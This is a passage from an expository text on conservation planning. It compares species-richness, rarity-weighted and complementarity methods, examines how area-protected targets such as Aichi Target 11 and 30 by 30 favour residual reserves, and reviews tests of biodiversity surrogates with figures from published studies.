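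One plan used the individual range maps, with each species weighted from 1 for Least Concern to 8 for Critically Endangered. A second used weighted rarity, which multiplies the share of each species' range that lies in a cell by the same weight and adds up the results. The other four used richness maps. The main richness plan combined twelve maps, including separate ones for threatened species and for species with ranges under 50,000 km², so a bare count of species would probably have done worse.

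| Information used to rank the land | Average share of a species' range covered | Species with no protection |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve richness maps | 49.6% | 749 |
| Richness of small-range species | 39.5% | 819 |
| Richness of threatened species | 33.4% | 3,272 |
| Richness of small-range species and of threatened species | 49.8% | 473 |
| Individual range maps | 54.9% | 1 |
| Weighted rarity | 56.1% | 165 |

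The plan for small-range species alone is not directly comparable with the rest, because its maps covered only 7.44% of the land.

The main richness plan put about 94% of its priority land in South America, Asia and Africa. North America received 3.2% and Australia 1.9%. Using individual range maps raised North America's share to 10.8% and Australia's to 5.1%. A cell in Australia may have far fewer species than one in the Amazon, but its species may live nowhere else.

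The plan that counted only threatened species had the worst result, although a planner who cared most about species near extinction might well have chosen it. It left out 182 of the 784 Critically Endangered species entirely, compared with 60 for the main richness plan. The likely reason is that widespread species dominate this count too. Almost all Critically Endangered species (741 of 784) have small ranges, yet the maps of threatened species extend over 87% of the land, so a minority of wide-ranging threatened species must supply most of the records.

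The comparison favours the range-map plan in one respect. Veach and colleagues judged all six plans by the range maps they had given Zonation to produce that plan, and Zonation is designed to keep part of every species' range. This partly explains why the plan missed only one species.

The comparison is a sound test of whether adding up species discards useful information. The richness maps came from the same range maps, and the same software ranked the land. The main difference was that the planners added the species together first, so the software no longer had data on which species each cell contained. The comparison is much weaker evidence of how many animals each plan would save, because range maps include places where a species does not live and omit places where it does, the study had no reptiles, plants or insects, and a species present today may not survive. A stricter test would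 select land using some species and judge it by others. The size of the advantage also depends on the measure. The range-map plan led the main richness plan by only about five percentage points in average coverage, but it left out far fewer species altogether.

A smaller study, *Why should we reconsider using species richness in spatial conservation prioritization?* (2020), had a similar result using range maps for 134 marine mammal species. Two complementarity methods represented the species better than richness did, in every group of mammals and at every grid size.

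### Scoring protected areas one by one

A more elaborate score has the same weakness if it is calculated for each site separately. In 2013 Soizic Le Saout and colleagues scored the world's protected areas by the shares of species' ranges inside them, with extra weight for large shares. They picked 145 areas, covering 5.5% of all protected land, as candidates for World Heritage status. Kullberg, Toivonen and colleagues used Zonation to select the same total area from nearly the same data in *Complementarity and Area-Efficiency in the Prioritization of the Global Protected Area Network* (2015).

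| | Le Saout's selection | Zonation, any size | Zonation, areas over 1,000 km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of areas, excluding overlaps | 124 | 5,871 | 453 |
| Average share of a species' global range covered | 6.4% | 13.1% | 8.3% |
| Species with more than 99% of their range covered | 298 | 513 | 294 |
| Species with less than 1% of their range covered | 13,445 | 6,668 | 8,989 |

With no limit on size, Zonation doubled the average coverage and halved the number of species with almost no coverage. Complementarity explains only part of this gain. Zonation also weighed benefits against area, whereas Le Saout's score ignored size and so favoured very large parks. When Kullberg and co-authors restricted Zonation to areas over 1,000 km², it lost most of its lead in average coverage, and slightly fewer species were almost completely covered. It still left a third fewer species with almost no coverage.

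An agency might reasonably prefer 124 large parks to 5,871 small ones, because large parks generally withstand outside pressure better. But the 1,000 km² limit lets it favour large parks openly and see how many species that preference leaves out.

### Weighting species by rarity

The simplest repair to a richness ranking is to make rare species count for more. Let kᵢ be the number of sites where species *i* lives, and let rᵢⱼ again be 1 if it lives at site *j* and 0 if not. The *rarity-weighted richness* of site *j* is then

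Σᵢ rᵢⱼ / kᵢ.

A species that lives at one site adds 1 to that site's score, and a species that lives at twenty sites adds 0.05 to each. In the example at the start of this section, species a, b and c each live at two sites and the others at one, so the scores are:

- P: ½ + ½ + ½ + 1 = 2.5
- Q: ½ + ½ + ½ = 1.5
- R: 1 + 1 = 2

The ranking is now P, R, Q, and the planner who buys the top two gets all six species.

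The repair can still fail, because it sets each site's score before the planner selects any sites and doesn't update it afterward. Suppose there is a fourth site, S, with the same two species as R. Species e and f now live at two sites each, so R and S each score 1 and drop below Q. The planner buys P and Q again and gets four species, although P with either R or S would still provide all six.

The method seldom does this badly on real datasets. *A comparison of reserve selection algorithms using data on terrestrial vertebrates* (Csuti, Polasky and colleagues, 1997) provides the most direct comparison with a proven optimum, using records of 426 species at 441 sites in Oregon. According to Albuquerque and Beier's summary, rarity-weighted richness represented almost as many species as the exact solution and slightly more than simulated annealing.

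Albuquerque and Beier compared rarity-weighted richness with Zonation at twelve budgets, from 5% to 60% of the sites in each of their eleven datasets. Rarity-weighted richness represented more species in 43 of the 132 comparisons, fewer in 30, and the same number in 59. On average, its improvement over a random choice of sites was 4% larger than Zonation's. It usually represented at least 99% of the species, which left little room for a better method to improve on it. At the 5% budget, where the choice of sites matters most, its improvement over random ranged from 15% smaller than Zonation's to almost three times as large.

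*Evaluating the performance of rarity as a surrogate in site prioritization*, by Astudillo-Scalia and de Albuquerque, later tested three rarity scores on 14 datasets, eight of them from GBIF, an international database of species records. According to GBIF, all three scores performed better than plain richness every time, and rarity-weighted richness did best.

The global vertebrate study fits these results. Its weighted rarity plan covered 99.2% of the 21,075 species and missed 165, only 34 of which had ranges under 50,000 km². Each cell contains such a small share of a fairly widespread species' range that the species hardly affects the score, so it gets protection only where it happens to live alongside rarer ones. Rarity weighting is therefore a good first approximation that anyone can calculate in a spreadsheet. A planner who has the species lists and the software can do better, and will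 need the software anyway to keep sites compact or to compare several good plans.

### When a count is still defensible

If a planner can buy only one site and the region has no reserves yet, the site with the most species is the right choice, assuming all sites cost the same and every species matters equally. Ranking sites by species count is also correct if no two sites share a species, because each site then adds only new species.

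In other cases, planners may have only a species count. The Natural History Museum's *Quantitative area-selection methods* points out that a planner can rank sites by richness without knowing which species they contain, and can even use estimated counts for places nobody has fully surveyed. Selecting sites by complementarity does require knowing which species are present. Kullberg and colleagues likewise accept scoring as a way to judge individual sites quickly when nobody can analyse the whole landscape.

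Species counts are a riskier measure of progress. Fletcher and colleagues reanalysed 33 years of bird surveys on abandoned farmland in north-east England, where the aim was to let woodland return. Woodland bird species and individuals both became more numerous, but total richness fell because farmland birds left. Anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that the project was failing. Researchers who record only a total cannot later work out which species were present. Fletcher and colleagues recommend recording individual species from the start and never reporting total richness alone.

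### How the fault shows in a plan

The first warning sign is a map on which most of the priorities lie close together in one type of country, as with the 94% on three continents. This clustering does not prove that the score is faulty, because species with narrow ranges can also be concentrated, as palms are in Central America.

A table showing which species occur at each selected site is more informative. Dividing the number of records in the table by the number of species gives 1.75 for P and Q and 1 for P and R. Planners may choose a high ratio deliberately as insurance, but it is suspicious when the extra records are mostly of common species while other species have none.

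The clearest evidence is a list of the species with no coverage. Average coverage does not reveal them. The weighted rarity plan had the highest average of the six global plans but still left out 165 species. A small budget can make some omissions unavoidable, but the planner should be able to explain each one. In the example, the planner could not justify omitting e and f, because buying R instead of Q would have protected both without losing any other species. Both the table and the list require the names of the species at each site, so a planner who has kept just the counts can only check the map for clustering.

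## When the score is the area protected

Protected area can be measured from a map of boundaries, without a species list. This makes it one of the simplest conservation scores to calculate, and since 2010 governments have reported it more readily than any other. The effect of maximizing it is easiest to see in software, because researchers can rerun the same simulated world and change only the objective.

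### One planner, three objectives

In *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to build a planner called CAPTAIN. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to increase a number called the reward. The simulated region is a grid of cells, each holding individuals of many species. Individuals die, others replace them, and species spread between cells. Human disturbance, such as logging or trawling, increases over time, and the climate warms. Disturbance raises death rates, more for some species than for others, and lowers the number of individuals a cell can support. At each time step, the planner may buy one planning unit, a five-by-five block of cells, if the budget allows. Protecting a unit reduces disturbance inside it and keeps it low, but doesn't affect the climate.

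A small neural network chooses the units by giving each one a probability of selection. It can base that probability on a few summary figures, such as how many of the unit's species are not yet in any protected unit (a form of complementarity), how many rare species it has, and how its cost compares with the remaining budget.

Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that convert the figures into probabilities. The program takes the current weights θ, adds a different random change εₚ in each of P parallel runs, and plays out a whole simulation with each altered version. If Rₚ is the reward from run *p* and R̄ is the recent average reward, the update is in essence

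θ ← θ + λ · (1/P) Σₚ (Rₚ − R̄)εₚ,

where λ sets the size of the step. A random change that earned more than the average pulls the weights towards itself, and one that earned less pushes them away. Whether the change saved any species affects the update only if R depends on species.

Silvestro and co-authors trained the planner on three versions of R. The first counted the species surviving at the end. The second added up the commercial value of the surviving species, such as the price of their timber. The third counted protected cells, whatever lived in them. All three planners had full survey data at every time step. The team ran each planner in 250 simulations with the same budget but different species, disturbance and climate, and compared the results with those of a policy that bought units at random.

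| What the reward counted | Average result compared with buying at random |
|---|---|
| Surviving species | 26% more species protected |
| Commercial value of surviving species | Species losses 10.9% lower |
| Protected cells | 27.6% more cells protected, species losses 13.6% higher |

The planner rewarded for area bought the cheapest cells. In CAPTAIN, more disturbed cells cost more to protect, so the cheapest are those that people have hardly touched. Protecting them removes little disturbance, which probably explains why the extra land did so little for species.

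The 13.6% figure is an average over very uneven results. The cheap cells happened to suit many species in some simulations but not in others. Overall, the losses did not differ significantly from those under random buying, and the same was true for the planner rewarded for commercial value. The experiment shows that protecting over a quarter more land brought no reliable benefit to species, but it does not establish that maximizing area is worse than buying at random.

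The result also depends on how the simulation sets costs. If every unit cost the same, every plan that spent the whole budget would protect the same area and earn the same reward. Area is most misleading as a score when the places that need protection are also the expensive ones. In the real world they usually are, because the farming, logging or fishing that threatens a place also makes it expensive to buy.

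The planner rewarded for area protected far fewer species than two planners that had poorer information but were rewarded for protecting species. In a separate set of runs, the team kept the species reward and varied the surveys. One planner received lists of the species in each cell, updated at every step but with the sort of errors that volunteers make, and it protected 24.9% more species than random buying. The other had only one perfect survey, at the start, and protected 20% more than random buying.

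Even with the right objective, the reserves did not save every species they contained. In one simulation that Silvestro and colleagues examined closely, the planner's ten protected units contained 447 species, but only 421 species were alive at the end. They attribute the difference to climate change, which the reserves could not stop.

CAPTAIN also did better than Marxan. When both programs spent the whole budget at once, CAPTAIN lost fewer species in 64% of the simulations, with an average improvement of 9.2%. When both bought one unit per step and CAPTAIN had new survey data each time, it did better in 77.2% of simulations and cut losses by 18.5%. Another test used real data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with a budget that covered at most 10% of the planning units. CAPTAIN placed at least a tenth of every species' range in reserves in 68% of its runs, compared with at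 most 2% for Marxan.

These comparisons somewhat favour CAPTAIN. Marxan is built for the minimum-set problem, and the team had to add penalties to keep it within a fixed budget. CAPTAIN had also trained in the kind of simulated world used for the first two comparisons. An exact solver would have been a harder test on the Madagascar data. None of this affects the comparison between the three rewards, since the planner was the same each time.

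### The cheapest 17% of the world's land

The simulated region does not show how much a real area target would help real species. Venter, Fuller and colleagues (2014) examined the target that governments set in 2010, to protect 17% of the world's land by 2020, in *Targeting Global Protected Area Expansion for Imperiled Biodiversity*. They mapped 4,118 threatened birds, mammals and amphibians against the reserves that existed in 2012. Of these species, 17% did not occur in any reserve, and 85% had less protection than they were likely to need.

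The team based its standard for adequate protection on the size of a species' range. A species with a range under 1,000 km² needed all of it inside reserves, and one with a range over 250,000 km² needed 10%. Between those limits, the required share fell linearly with the logarithm of the range size, so a species with about 16,000 km² needed 55%.

Venter and co-authors then used Marxan to plan several expansions of the world's reserves. They measured cost mainly as the farm income a country would give up each year. Every plan had to meet each country's area target, which was 17% unless the country had proposed another figure.

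| Plan | Share of land protected | Farm income given up per year | Species with enough protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves in 2012 | 12.9% | – | 603 |
| Cheapest land | 18.2% | $4.9 billion | 852 |
| Cheapest land, with 17% of every ecoregion | 20.2% | $24.8 billion | 867 |
| Some preference for threatened species | 19.4% | $7.4 billion | 1,848 |
| Enough protection for every species | 20.2% | $42.5 billion | 4,118 |

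Buying the cheapest land would give 249 more species enough protection. Giving some weight to threatened species would raise that number to 1,245, five times as many, for one and a half times the cost. The extra $2.5 billion a year is about $2.5 million for each additional species, compared with almost $20 million per species under the cheapest plan.

The plan with some preference for species covers more land than the cheapest one, but a comparison of the third and fifth plans rules out the extra land as the explanation for the gain. Their total areas differ by less than 0.1%, so a government that looked only at area could not tell them apart, yet one gives enough protection to 867 species and the other to all 4,118.

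The third plan used a popular remedy, spreading reserves evenly across ecoregions, which are large areas with their own characteristic natural communities. It cost five times as much as the cheapest plan and brought only 15 more species up to the standard. Most of the species that reached the standard had very large ranges. A species confined to one valley gains nothing from a reserve elsewhere in its ecoregion, and planners who meet the requirement on the cheapest land have no reason to choose that valley.

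Venter and colleagues also raised the national area targets in steps to 30%. The cost of the cheapest plan rose steeply, but each extra dollar brought few more species up to the standard.

The study's standard measures how much of a species' range lies in reserves, so it can't show how many species would survive. Some face hunting or disease that a reserve boundary does not stop. The costs also leave out running the reserves and giving up mining and timber. Errors in the range maps seem to matter less. When the team deleted between a quarter and a half of each range at random, to imitate places where the maps wrongly show a species, coverage fell by about 5% on average and the relationship between cost and species kept its shape. The weakest assumption is that the cheapest plan, which came from a solver and not a parliament, predicts what governments would do if they went on as before.

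### Aichi Target 11

The 17% figure came from Aichi Target 11, one of 20 targets that the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted in 2010. The target also called for protecting 10% of the sea. Beyond the percentages, it called for reserves in places important for biodiversity, and for networks that were ecologically representative, well connected, and effectively and equitably managed.

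Governments mostly pursued the percentages. *Prevent perverse outcomes from global protected area policy* (Barnes, Glew and colleagues, 2018) explains that a percentage is simple and cheap to measure, and that ministers can compare it across countries. The other clauses require surveys, years of waiting and awkward judgements. The paper compares the focus on percentages to judging a health service by its number of hospital beds, without asking whether it has trained staff or whether the patients live, and presents it as a case of Goodhart's law.

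Scoring plans by area protected most directly affects where reserves go. If every square kilometre counts the same and some cost far less than others, the easiest way to raise the total is to protect large areas that few others want. The result is a *residual reserve*, which changes little because farmers, loggers, miners or fishers had little use for the place anyway.

Barnes and colleagues list several other risks. A government can declare a reserve but give it no staff or equipment, creating a "paper park". It can spread a fixed budget over more land until even the older reserves lack rangers. Each new reserve also uses up some political goodwill, so creating several easy ones may leave less support for protecting a threatened place where a reserve is harder to create, and that place may deteriorate in the meantime. Pressure on a government also drops once it passes the 17% threshold,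 however much more protection its wildlife needs.

These are mostly arguments from incentives, and the evidence for them is uneven. Visconti, Butchart and colleagues (2019) found support for several. Many reserves created after 2010 were in places that mattered unusually little for biodiversity. More than half of those created before 1992 had since come under growing human pressure. Governments had also shrunk thousands of reserves or removed their legal protection. A percentage can hide that last loss completely, because a country that opens 1,000 km² of threatened forest to logging and protects 1,000 km² of desert instead keeps the same total.

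### Residual reserves on land and at sea

Countries favored cheap land for reserves before Target 11 existed. Venter and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff, *High and Far*, which found that countries had put their reserves in high, distant places of low value for farming. Governments adopted the Aichi targets a year later, so Target 11 cannot have caused this pattern and at most gave governments credit for continuing it.

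This weakens a simple appeal to Goodhart's law, because area was already a poor guide to conservation before governments began to pursue it. The target could still do harm if it turned a habit that planners had been trying to correct into a measure of success.

The sea offers more room than land for residual reserves, because a country's waters may stretch hundreds of kilometres from shore and much of that area has few users. In the title of a 2015 paper on marine reserves, Rodolphe Devillers and colleagues asked whether governments were favouring "ease of establishment over need for protection". Visconti and colleagues cite it for the finding that the pattern on land extends to the oceans, where very large reserves lie in remote waters that face no immediate threat. The rezoning of the Great Barrier Reef, described earlier, followed the same pattern within a single park.

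Brazil shows how quickly remote reserves can change a country's score. In March 2018 it created very large reserves around two isolated Atlantic island groups (Saint Peter and Saint Paul, and Trindade and Martim Vaz). The protected share of its waters rose from about 1.5% to about 25%, well past the 10% target. In a letter to *Science* that year, Rafael Magris and Robert Pressey argued that the new reserves were largely residual and did little for the threatened habitats closer to shore.

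A remote reserve can be justified, because fishing fleets move, roads reach new forests, and protection is cheapest before anyone has invested in a place. In the earlier impact calculation, a higher forecast of loss in the remote areas could reverse the choice between plans. Barnes and colleagues suggest a separate target for wilderness, so that governments could protect places because they are intact, without presenting them as help for threatened species. A planner who defends a remote reserve should be able to say what is likely to threaten it and roughly when, which the percentage of land or sea protected does not show.

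### Thirty per cent by 2030

In 2022, governments replaced Target 11 with Target 3 of the Kunming-Montreal framework, often called "30 by 30", which raised the goal to at least 30% each of land and inland waters and of sea and coast by 2030. Countries may count places that keep their wildlife even though conservation is not their main purpose, under the category "other effective area-based conservation measures".

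The target has many clauses on quality. It gives special weight to areas of particular importance for biodiversity. Governments are to conserve and manage the areas effectively, in systems that are representative, well connected and equitably governed, and to respect the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities. Most of these points also appear in the criticism of Target 11.

Measurement has not kept up with the wording. *Planning, monitoring, reporting and review* (2026), an August draft decision from the Subsidiary Body on Implementation of the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), lists total coverage among the four required indicators that countries reported most. It also notes that countries made limited use of the optional breakdowns, such as those by type of ecosystem.

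There is much less data on the other clauses. The CBD Secretariat's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) finds that little monitoring or reporting covers equitable governance, Indigenous territories, or how reserves fit into the wider landscape. Only 48% of governments had national targets that addressed, even partly, at least half of Target 3's elements. An earlier version, the CBD Secretariat's *Draft global report on collective progress* (2026), notes that some countries lack the baseline data, especially for deep water, to judge whether ecosystems are healthy or reserves are well managed. The conservation charity WWF says connectivity is also poorly developed in practice.

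*30x30 Global Assessment 2026* (2026), published by Campaign for Nature, which advocates for the target, puts coverage at about 20% of land and 10% of the sea. Two years earlier, the UN's official stocktake, as reported by the policy institute IISD, put it at 17.6% and 8.4%. Land coverage has risen by a little over one percentage point a year, and reaching 30% by 2030 would take about twice that pace. The gap is wider at sea, where existing commitments would bring coverage to only about 12%.

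More than 50 countries and territories already report at least 30% of their land as protected, according to Campaign for Nature, but this may mean little for some habitats and species. In the group's figures, reserves cover 13% of the world's grasslands and 3% of offshore and deep-sea ecosystems, and only 14% of threatened species have enough protected habitat. Fewer than 7% of protected and conserved areas have reported any assessment of how well they are managed, and such ratings track impact only weakly, as an earlier section described.

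The same assessment cites a study of more than 160,000 reserves on land, 73% of which lost habitat between 2003 and 2019. The strictest reserves lost less than the others, and Campaign for Nature treats this as evidence that effective protection works. It may be, but the strictest reserves might also have lost less because governments placed them in the most remote areas. The losses in other reserves do not prove that protection failed either, since unprotected land nearby may have lost far more. Testing either interpretation would require matching reserves with similar land that has weaker protection or none.

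Countries will miss the 2030 targets unless they speed up rapidly, according to the global review that governments completed at COP17, the October 2026 conference in Yerevan (Carbon Brief, *COP17*, 2026). The conference adopted nearly 50 decisions, including one on protected areas, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The draft of that decision, in the CBD Subsidiary Body on Scientific, Technical and Technological Advice's *Scientific and technical needs to support the implementation* (2026), proposed stronger guidance on monitoring what happens to species and ecosystems inside reserves, and on connecting reserves. This guidance would help countries that want to measure quality, but it would not oblige the rest to do so.

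The conference's main response to the review, the Yerevan Pathway, prioritizes money for developing countries and action on subsidies that harm nature. These subsidies may also influence where reserves are located. When a government pays people to farm or fish, productive land and water become more valuable and therefore more expensive to protect. Cutting those payments would narrow the price difference that makes remote reserves attractive, without changing the wording of Target 3.

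### The case for an area target

Critics of area targets also see considerable value in them. Barnes and colleagues call the percentage a powerful motivator and note that people trust numbers. In *'Dangerous Targets' revisited*, Agardy, Claudet and Day warn that marine targets can create a false impression of success, but they also point out that a figure can deter governments from making grand claims about ocean protection that nobody can check. Outsiders can add up the reserves on a map more easily than they can check a minister's statement that the nation's reefs are "well managed".

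It is harder to establish how much area targets have influenced governments. Good Morning America's *World meets 10-year target to increase area of protected land on Earth* (2021) reported an official stocktake from that year, which found that the world had met its goal for protected land and that over 42% of the coverage had been added in the previous ten years. Two years earlier, Visconti and colleagues had argued that there was no evidence that percentage targets had motivated anyone. They noted that governments created reserves half as fast between 2010 and 2014 as in the five years before the target.

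The two findings are compatible, because governments may have hurried as the deadline approached. Neither settles how much governments would have protected without the target. Silvestro and colleagues note that governments did not fully meet any of the 20 Aichi targets, so the success on land was limited to meeting one numerical part of Target 11.

Visconti and colleagues would replace the percentage target with a commitment to retain and restore the biodiversity value of every site of global importance. Their main candidates for these sites are *key biodiversity areas*, which experts identify by criteria such as the presence of threatened species. Countries would compare each site's populations and habitats with a reference level. This would reveal parks that are protected only on paper and give no credit for protecting empty desert. But countries would have to monitor more than 16,000 sites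 regularly, and the list of key biodiversity areas is still incomplete for many groups of species.

That proposal judges sites by outcome rather than by the impact of protection. Visconti and colleagues chose this approach because estimating what would have happened without protection might delay or deter countries. Barnes and colleagues would rather have such estimates from the start, at least for deforestation, where satellite images and matched comparisons make them feasible. An outcome measure is easier to use, but good rains can raise it, as they did for the fenced marsupials.

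Some planners would keep the percentage target but choose the sites better. Plumptre, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *Targeting site conservation to increase the effectiveness of new global biodiversity targets*, propose using the criteria for key biodiversity areas to decide which places should make up the 30%. Venter's results support this approach, because all those expansion plans met the national area targets, including the plan that gave all 4,118 species enough protection. The harm came from minimizing cost alone. An area target can even help if it is a minimum that every plan must meet while maximizing species survival, because it commits a government to a large total before the argument over locations begins.

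Barnes and colleagues doubt that governments will attend to the second part while they can earn praise for the first. The record so far supports them, since Target 11 also had clauses on quality and countries still reported the percentage of area protected. A modest reform would require countries to publish that percentage together with the share of their threatened species that have enough protected habitat.

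### Why a government is not a solver

When CAPTAIN was rewarded for the area it protected, it selected a large area of cheap land, as many governments have, but for a different reason. Area was its only objective, and it optimized it correctly. Silvestro and colleagues needed only to change the reward to make the same design protect far more species.

A government can read the quality clauses and has scientists to explain them. It may sincerely want to save species and still choose the remote reserve, because farmers and fishers vote, compensation costs money, and the 2030 deadline is close. It understands the target but has other goals too, and a remote reserve satisfies the target while interfering least with those goals.

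One way to tell the two cases apart is to ask what would happen if somebody corrected the target's wording. A solver's plan would change at once, but a government's may hardly change, as the years since 2010 suggest, because the costs that shaped its choice remain. Target 3 covers quality in more detail than Target 11 did, but protecting threatened land costs a farmer the same income under either target.

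The two problems can also occur together. Suppose a ministry asks its analysts for the cheapest plan that reaches 30%, and they run Marxan or an exact solver with that objective. The solver will find the residual land more thoroughly than any official could, and the result will look like neutral technical advice. An analyst can repair the formula by adding targets for threatened species, but the new plan will cost more and the ministry may reject it.

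## Choosing and testing substitutes for what cannot be measured

Analysts can add targets only for threatened species that somebody has mapped, and most species have no map. In an older estimate, BirdLife International suggested that biologists had yet to describe more than 80% of the world's species. Detailed distributions existed for only a very small share of the described ones, mostly large and conspicuous animals. Every plan therefore optimizes surrogates, the mapped features that stand in for the rest. This assumes that places chosen for mapped features also suit unmapped species, and that a species recorded at a site today will still live there in fifty years. Researchers have tested both assumptions, and neither holds as well as planners would like.

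### The main kinds of surrogate

The global plans in the last two sections used birds, mammals and amphibians, which are better mapped than almost any other group. The argument for relying on a well-known group is that climate, mountains and seas limit the ranges of many kinds of organism at once. A plan that covers the full variety of a region's birds may therefore include much of the variety of its beetles. But it may also miss a great deal, because a bird can fly over a ridge that confines a snail to one valley.

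An *umbrella species* is one whose protection also protects many others that live in the same places. *Assessing Global Efforts in the Selection of Vertebrates as Umbrella Species* gives the giant panda as an example. The panda is also a *flagship species*, one that attracts public support and money, and planners sometimes confuse the two roles. Using an umbrella species makes planning easier because the planner needs good data on only one species.

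Planners can map vegetation types across the whole region from satellite images or aerial photographs, whereas species records are densest where biologists happened to look. A type of woodland also provides habitat for animals that nobody has surveyed. But two woods of the same type can have different insects, and hunters may have killed off the animals in one of them without changing how it looks from above.

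The last main kind of substitute is the physical environment: rock, soil, slope and climate. Planners can get these data almost anywhere, and rock and slope will stay in place as species move in response to a warming climate. One approach divides the land into classes, such as steep limestone or flat clay, and sets a target for each. Beier and de Albuquerque, in *Environmental diversity as a surrogate for species representation*, studied a continuous alternative. Planners plot each site on axes such as temperature and rainfall, then select sites so that no set of conditions lies far from a selected one. The method should work if each species does best in one band of conditions and becomes scarcer on either side of it. It is less reliable for species whose ranges depend on past clearing or on a barrier they never crossed.

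### Testing with species left out of the plan

To test a surrogate, researchers need a region with good records both of the surrogate and of other species. They select sites using only the surrogate, then count how many of the other species those sites contain. The count means little by itself, because even randomly chosen sites contain many species, and sometimes no plan of the same size could include them all. The *species accumulation index* takes account of both limits:

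(S − R) / (O − R)

Here S is the number of species in the sites selected with the surrogate, R is the average number in the same number of random sites, and O is the largest number that any plan of that size could include. Suppose a region has 100 test species, and S is 72, R is 60 and O is 90. The index is (72 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.4, so the surrogate achieved 40% of the gain over random selection that was possible with complete knowledge of the species. An index of 1 means the surrogate did as well as complete knowledge, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative value means it did worse than chance.

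*Evaluating β Diversity as a Surrogate for Species Representation at Fine Scale* (Beier and Albuquerque, 2016) used the index to test a rule that selects sites whose species lists differ as much as possible. The study applied the rule to 12 datasets of plants, birds and mammals, at five budgets from 15% to 35% of the sites, and took R from 1,000 random selections. The average index was 0.21. Six datasets scored between 0.31 and 0.45, but in five the rule did no better than chance at any budget. The test was also generous, because it used the same group of species to select the sites and to judge them, whereas a planner would want to use one group, such as birds, to protect another, such as beetles.

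The index exaggerates small differences when random sites do nearly as well as the best plan. With R at 88, O at 90 and S at 87, the surrogate plan has only one species fewer than a random one, but the index is −0.5. The index also depends on O, which Beier and Albuquerque took from Zonation. Zonation doesn't guarantee the best possible plan, so if a better one existed, their O was too low and their positive scores were too high.

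### What the tests found

In *Shortcuts for biodiversity conservation planning*, Rodrigues and Brooks (2007) used the index to compare 575 tests from 27 studies. Surrogates generally helped, but not by much. Using one group of species to represent another worked substantially better than using environmental data, and it worked better within one realm (land, sea or fresh water) than between realms. Surrogates also scored higher when the tests used extrapolated distributions instead of field records. Extrapolation may partly inflate these scores, because it smooths out local gaps where species' distributions differ. Rodrigues and Brooks conclude that planners can cautiously use well-known groups to represent lesser-known ones, at least within the same realm.

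Physical features did worse as substitutes in a larger review, *A review of selection-based tests of abiotic surrogates for species representation* (Beier, Sutcliffe and colleagues, 2015), which collected 622 tests from 19 study areas. Sites selected by physical features contained more species than an equal number of random sites in only 43% of the tests, and the average improvement over random selection was about 8%. For plants, which depend directly on soil and climate, the figures were 55% and 21%. The continuous method, environmental diversity, did better, with a median improvement of 42%.

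Beier and colleagues think planners could get more from physical data by dividing the land into finer classes and smaller sites, and by including neglected variables such as hydrology and distance from the coast. They also suggest first surveying species in a modest number of sites, which would show planners which physical variables matter most to species in that region and let them check the surrogate. This seems their most useful suggestion, because results vary so much from place to place that a good score in one region is weak evidence about another.

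The most discouraging results came from a test of umbrella species. In *Umbrellas and flagships*, Andelman and Fagan (2000) tested several schemes for choosing surrogate species, such as picking large carnivores, charismatic animals or wide-ranging species, on databases for the coastal sage scrub of southern California, the Columbia Plateau and the whole continental United States. No scheme protected significantly more species in any of the three than a similar number of species picked at random from the same database.

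This is a harder standard than the one in the accumulation index, which compares a surrogate with random sites. Any species is likely to guide a planner towards land with some natural habitat, so an umbrella species could easily beat random sites and still be no better than a species chosen at random. Andelman and Fagan's result therefore undermines the claim that a grizzly bear's size or fame makes it a better guide than a toad, but it doesn't show that planning for the bear is useless.

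Some evidence supports the use of umbrella species. *Single species conservation as an umbrella for management of landscape threats*, a study of the sage grouse in the American West, cites a global meta-analysis by Branton and Richardson that found other species more abundant where umbrella species were present. It also cites higher densities of sagebrush songbirds in areas that planners had prioritized for the grouse. Abundance is a closer measure of survival than a list of species is. But a set of sites that are each good for the grouse and the songbirds can still omit every species that avoids sagebrush, and only a test of complete plans would reveal that.

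Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. *Effectiveness of Biodiversity Surrogates for Conservation Planning* (Grantham, Pressey and colleagues, 2010) tested surrogates in two well-surveyed regions with five measures of effectiveness, and found what its subtitle calls "a kaleidoscope of variation". Some of the measures counted the species that a plan based on surrogates happened to include. Another checked whether the sites hardest to replace for the surrogate were also the hardest to replace for the species.

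According to Micheletti, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling opposite conclusions in umbrella species evaluation*, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about the boreal caribou, a wide-ranging Canadian deer, because the field still has no standard way to measure an umbrella species' value. For example, a reserve large enough for caribou will include many species wherever it lies, so a researcher who counts those species will judge the caribou a good surrogate. Another who compares the reserve with others of the same size may find that it protects no more species than they do.

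### When presence stands in for survival

Even when a species is mapped perfectly, its recorded presence is only a surrogate for its survival. A 1994 study by Chris Margules, Nicholls and Michael Usher examined limestone pavements at Ingleborough in northern England, where plants grow in the cracks of bare rock. They had selected the smallest set of pavements that included every plant once. This is the minimum set mentioned in the first section, which lost 36% of its species in 11 years.

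*Robustness of reserve selection procedures under temporal species turnover* (Rodrigues, Gregory and Gaston, 2000) examines whether planners could have predicted such losses. It uses a British census in which volunteers mapped the territories of breeding birds on farmland and woodland plots from 1974 to 1991. Between 1981 and 1991, a species was more likely to disappear from a plot if few pairs had bred there, and species that occupied few plots disappeared from a larger share of them. The number of species on a plot made no detectable difference, so selecting the plots with the most species would not have reduced the losses.

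The team then used one year's records to select plots in five ways and checked which species were still in those plots ten years later. They repeated this for eight pairs of years.

| Rule for selecting plots | Area needed | Species missing ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Each species at least once | Always the least | Always the most |
| Each species where it has most territories | Usually the most | Generally few |
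| Each species where it is densest | Moderate | Usually few |
| As above, with some choice of plot for commoner species | Less | Sometimes more |
| As above, with wide choice for the commonest species | Less again | More often more |

The first row is the minimum-set problem. An exact solver found the best answer every time, and that answer always had the highest losses of the five rules. All the rules generally did much better than random selection, so optimization is still worthwhile. Rodrigues and colleagues recommend keeping complementarity but representing species at the sites where they are most abundant, with the strictest requirements for the rarest species.

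The census plots averaged about 47 hectares, whereas Britain's special protection areas for birds averaged around 6,020. Small plots hold small populations, which vanish quickly, so a real reserve would probably lose species more slowly than these plots did. But a reserve has to last much longer than ten years. The comparison between the rules is therefore more reliable than the size of the losses.

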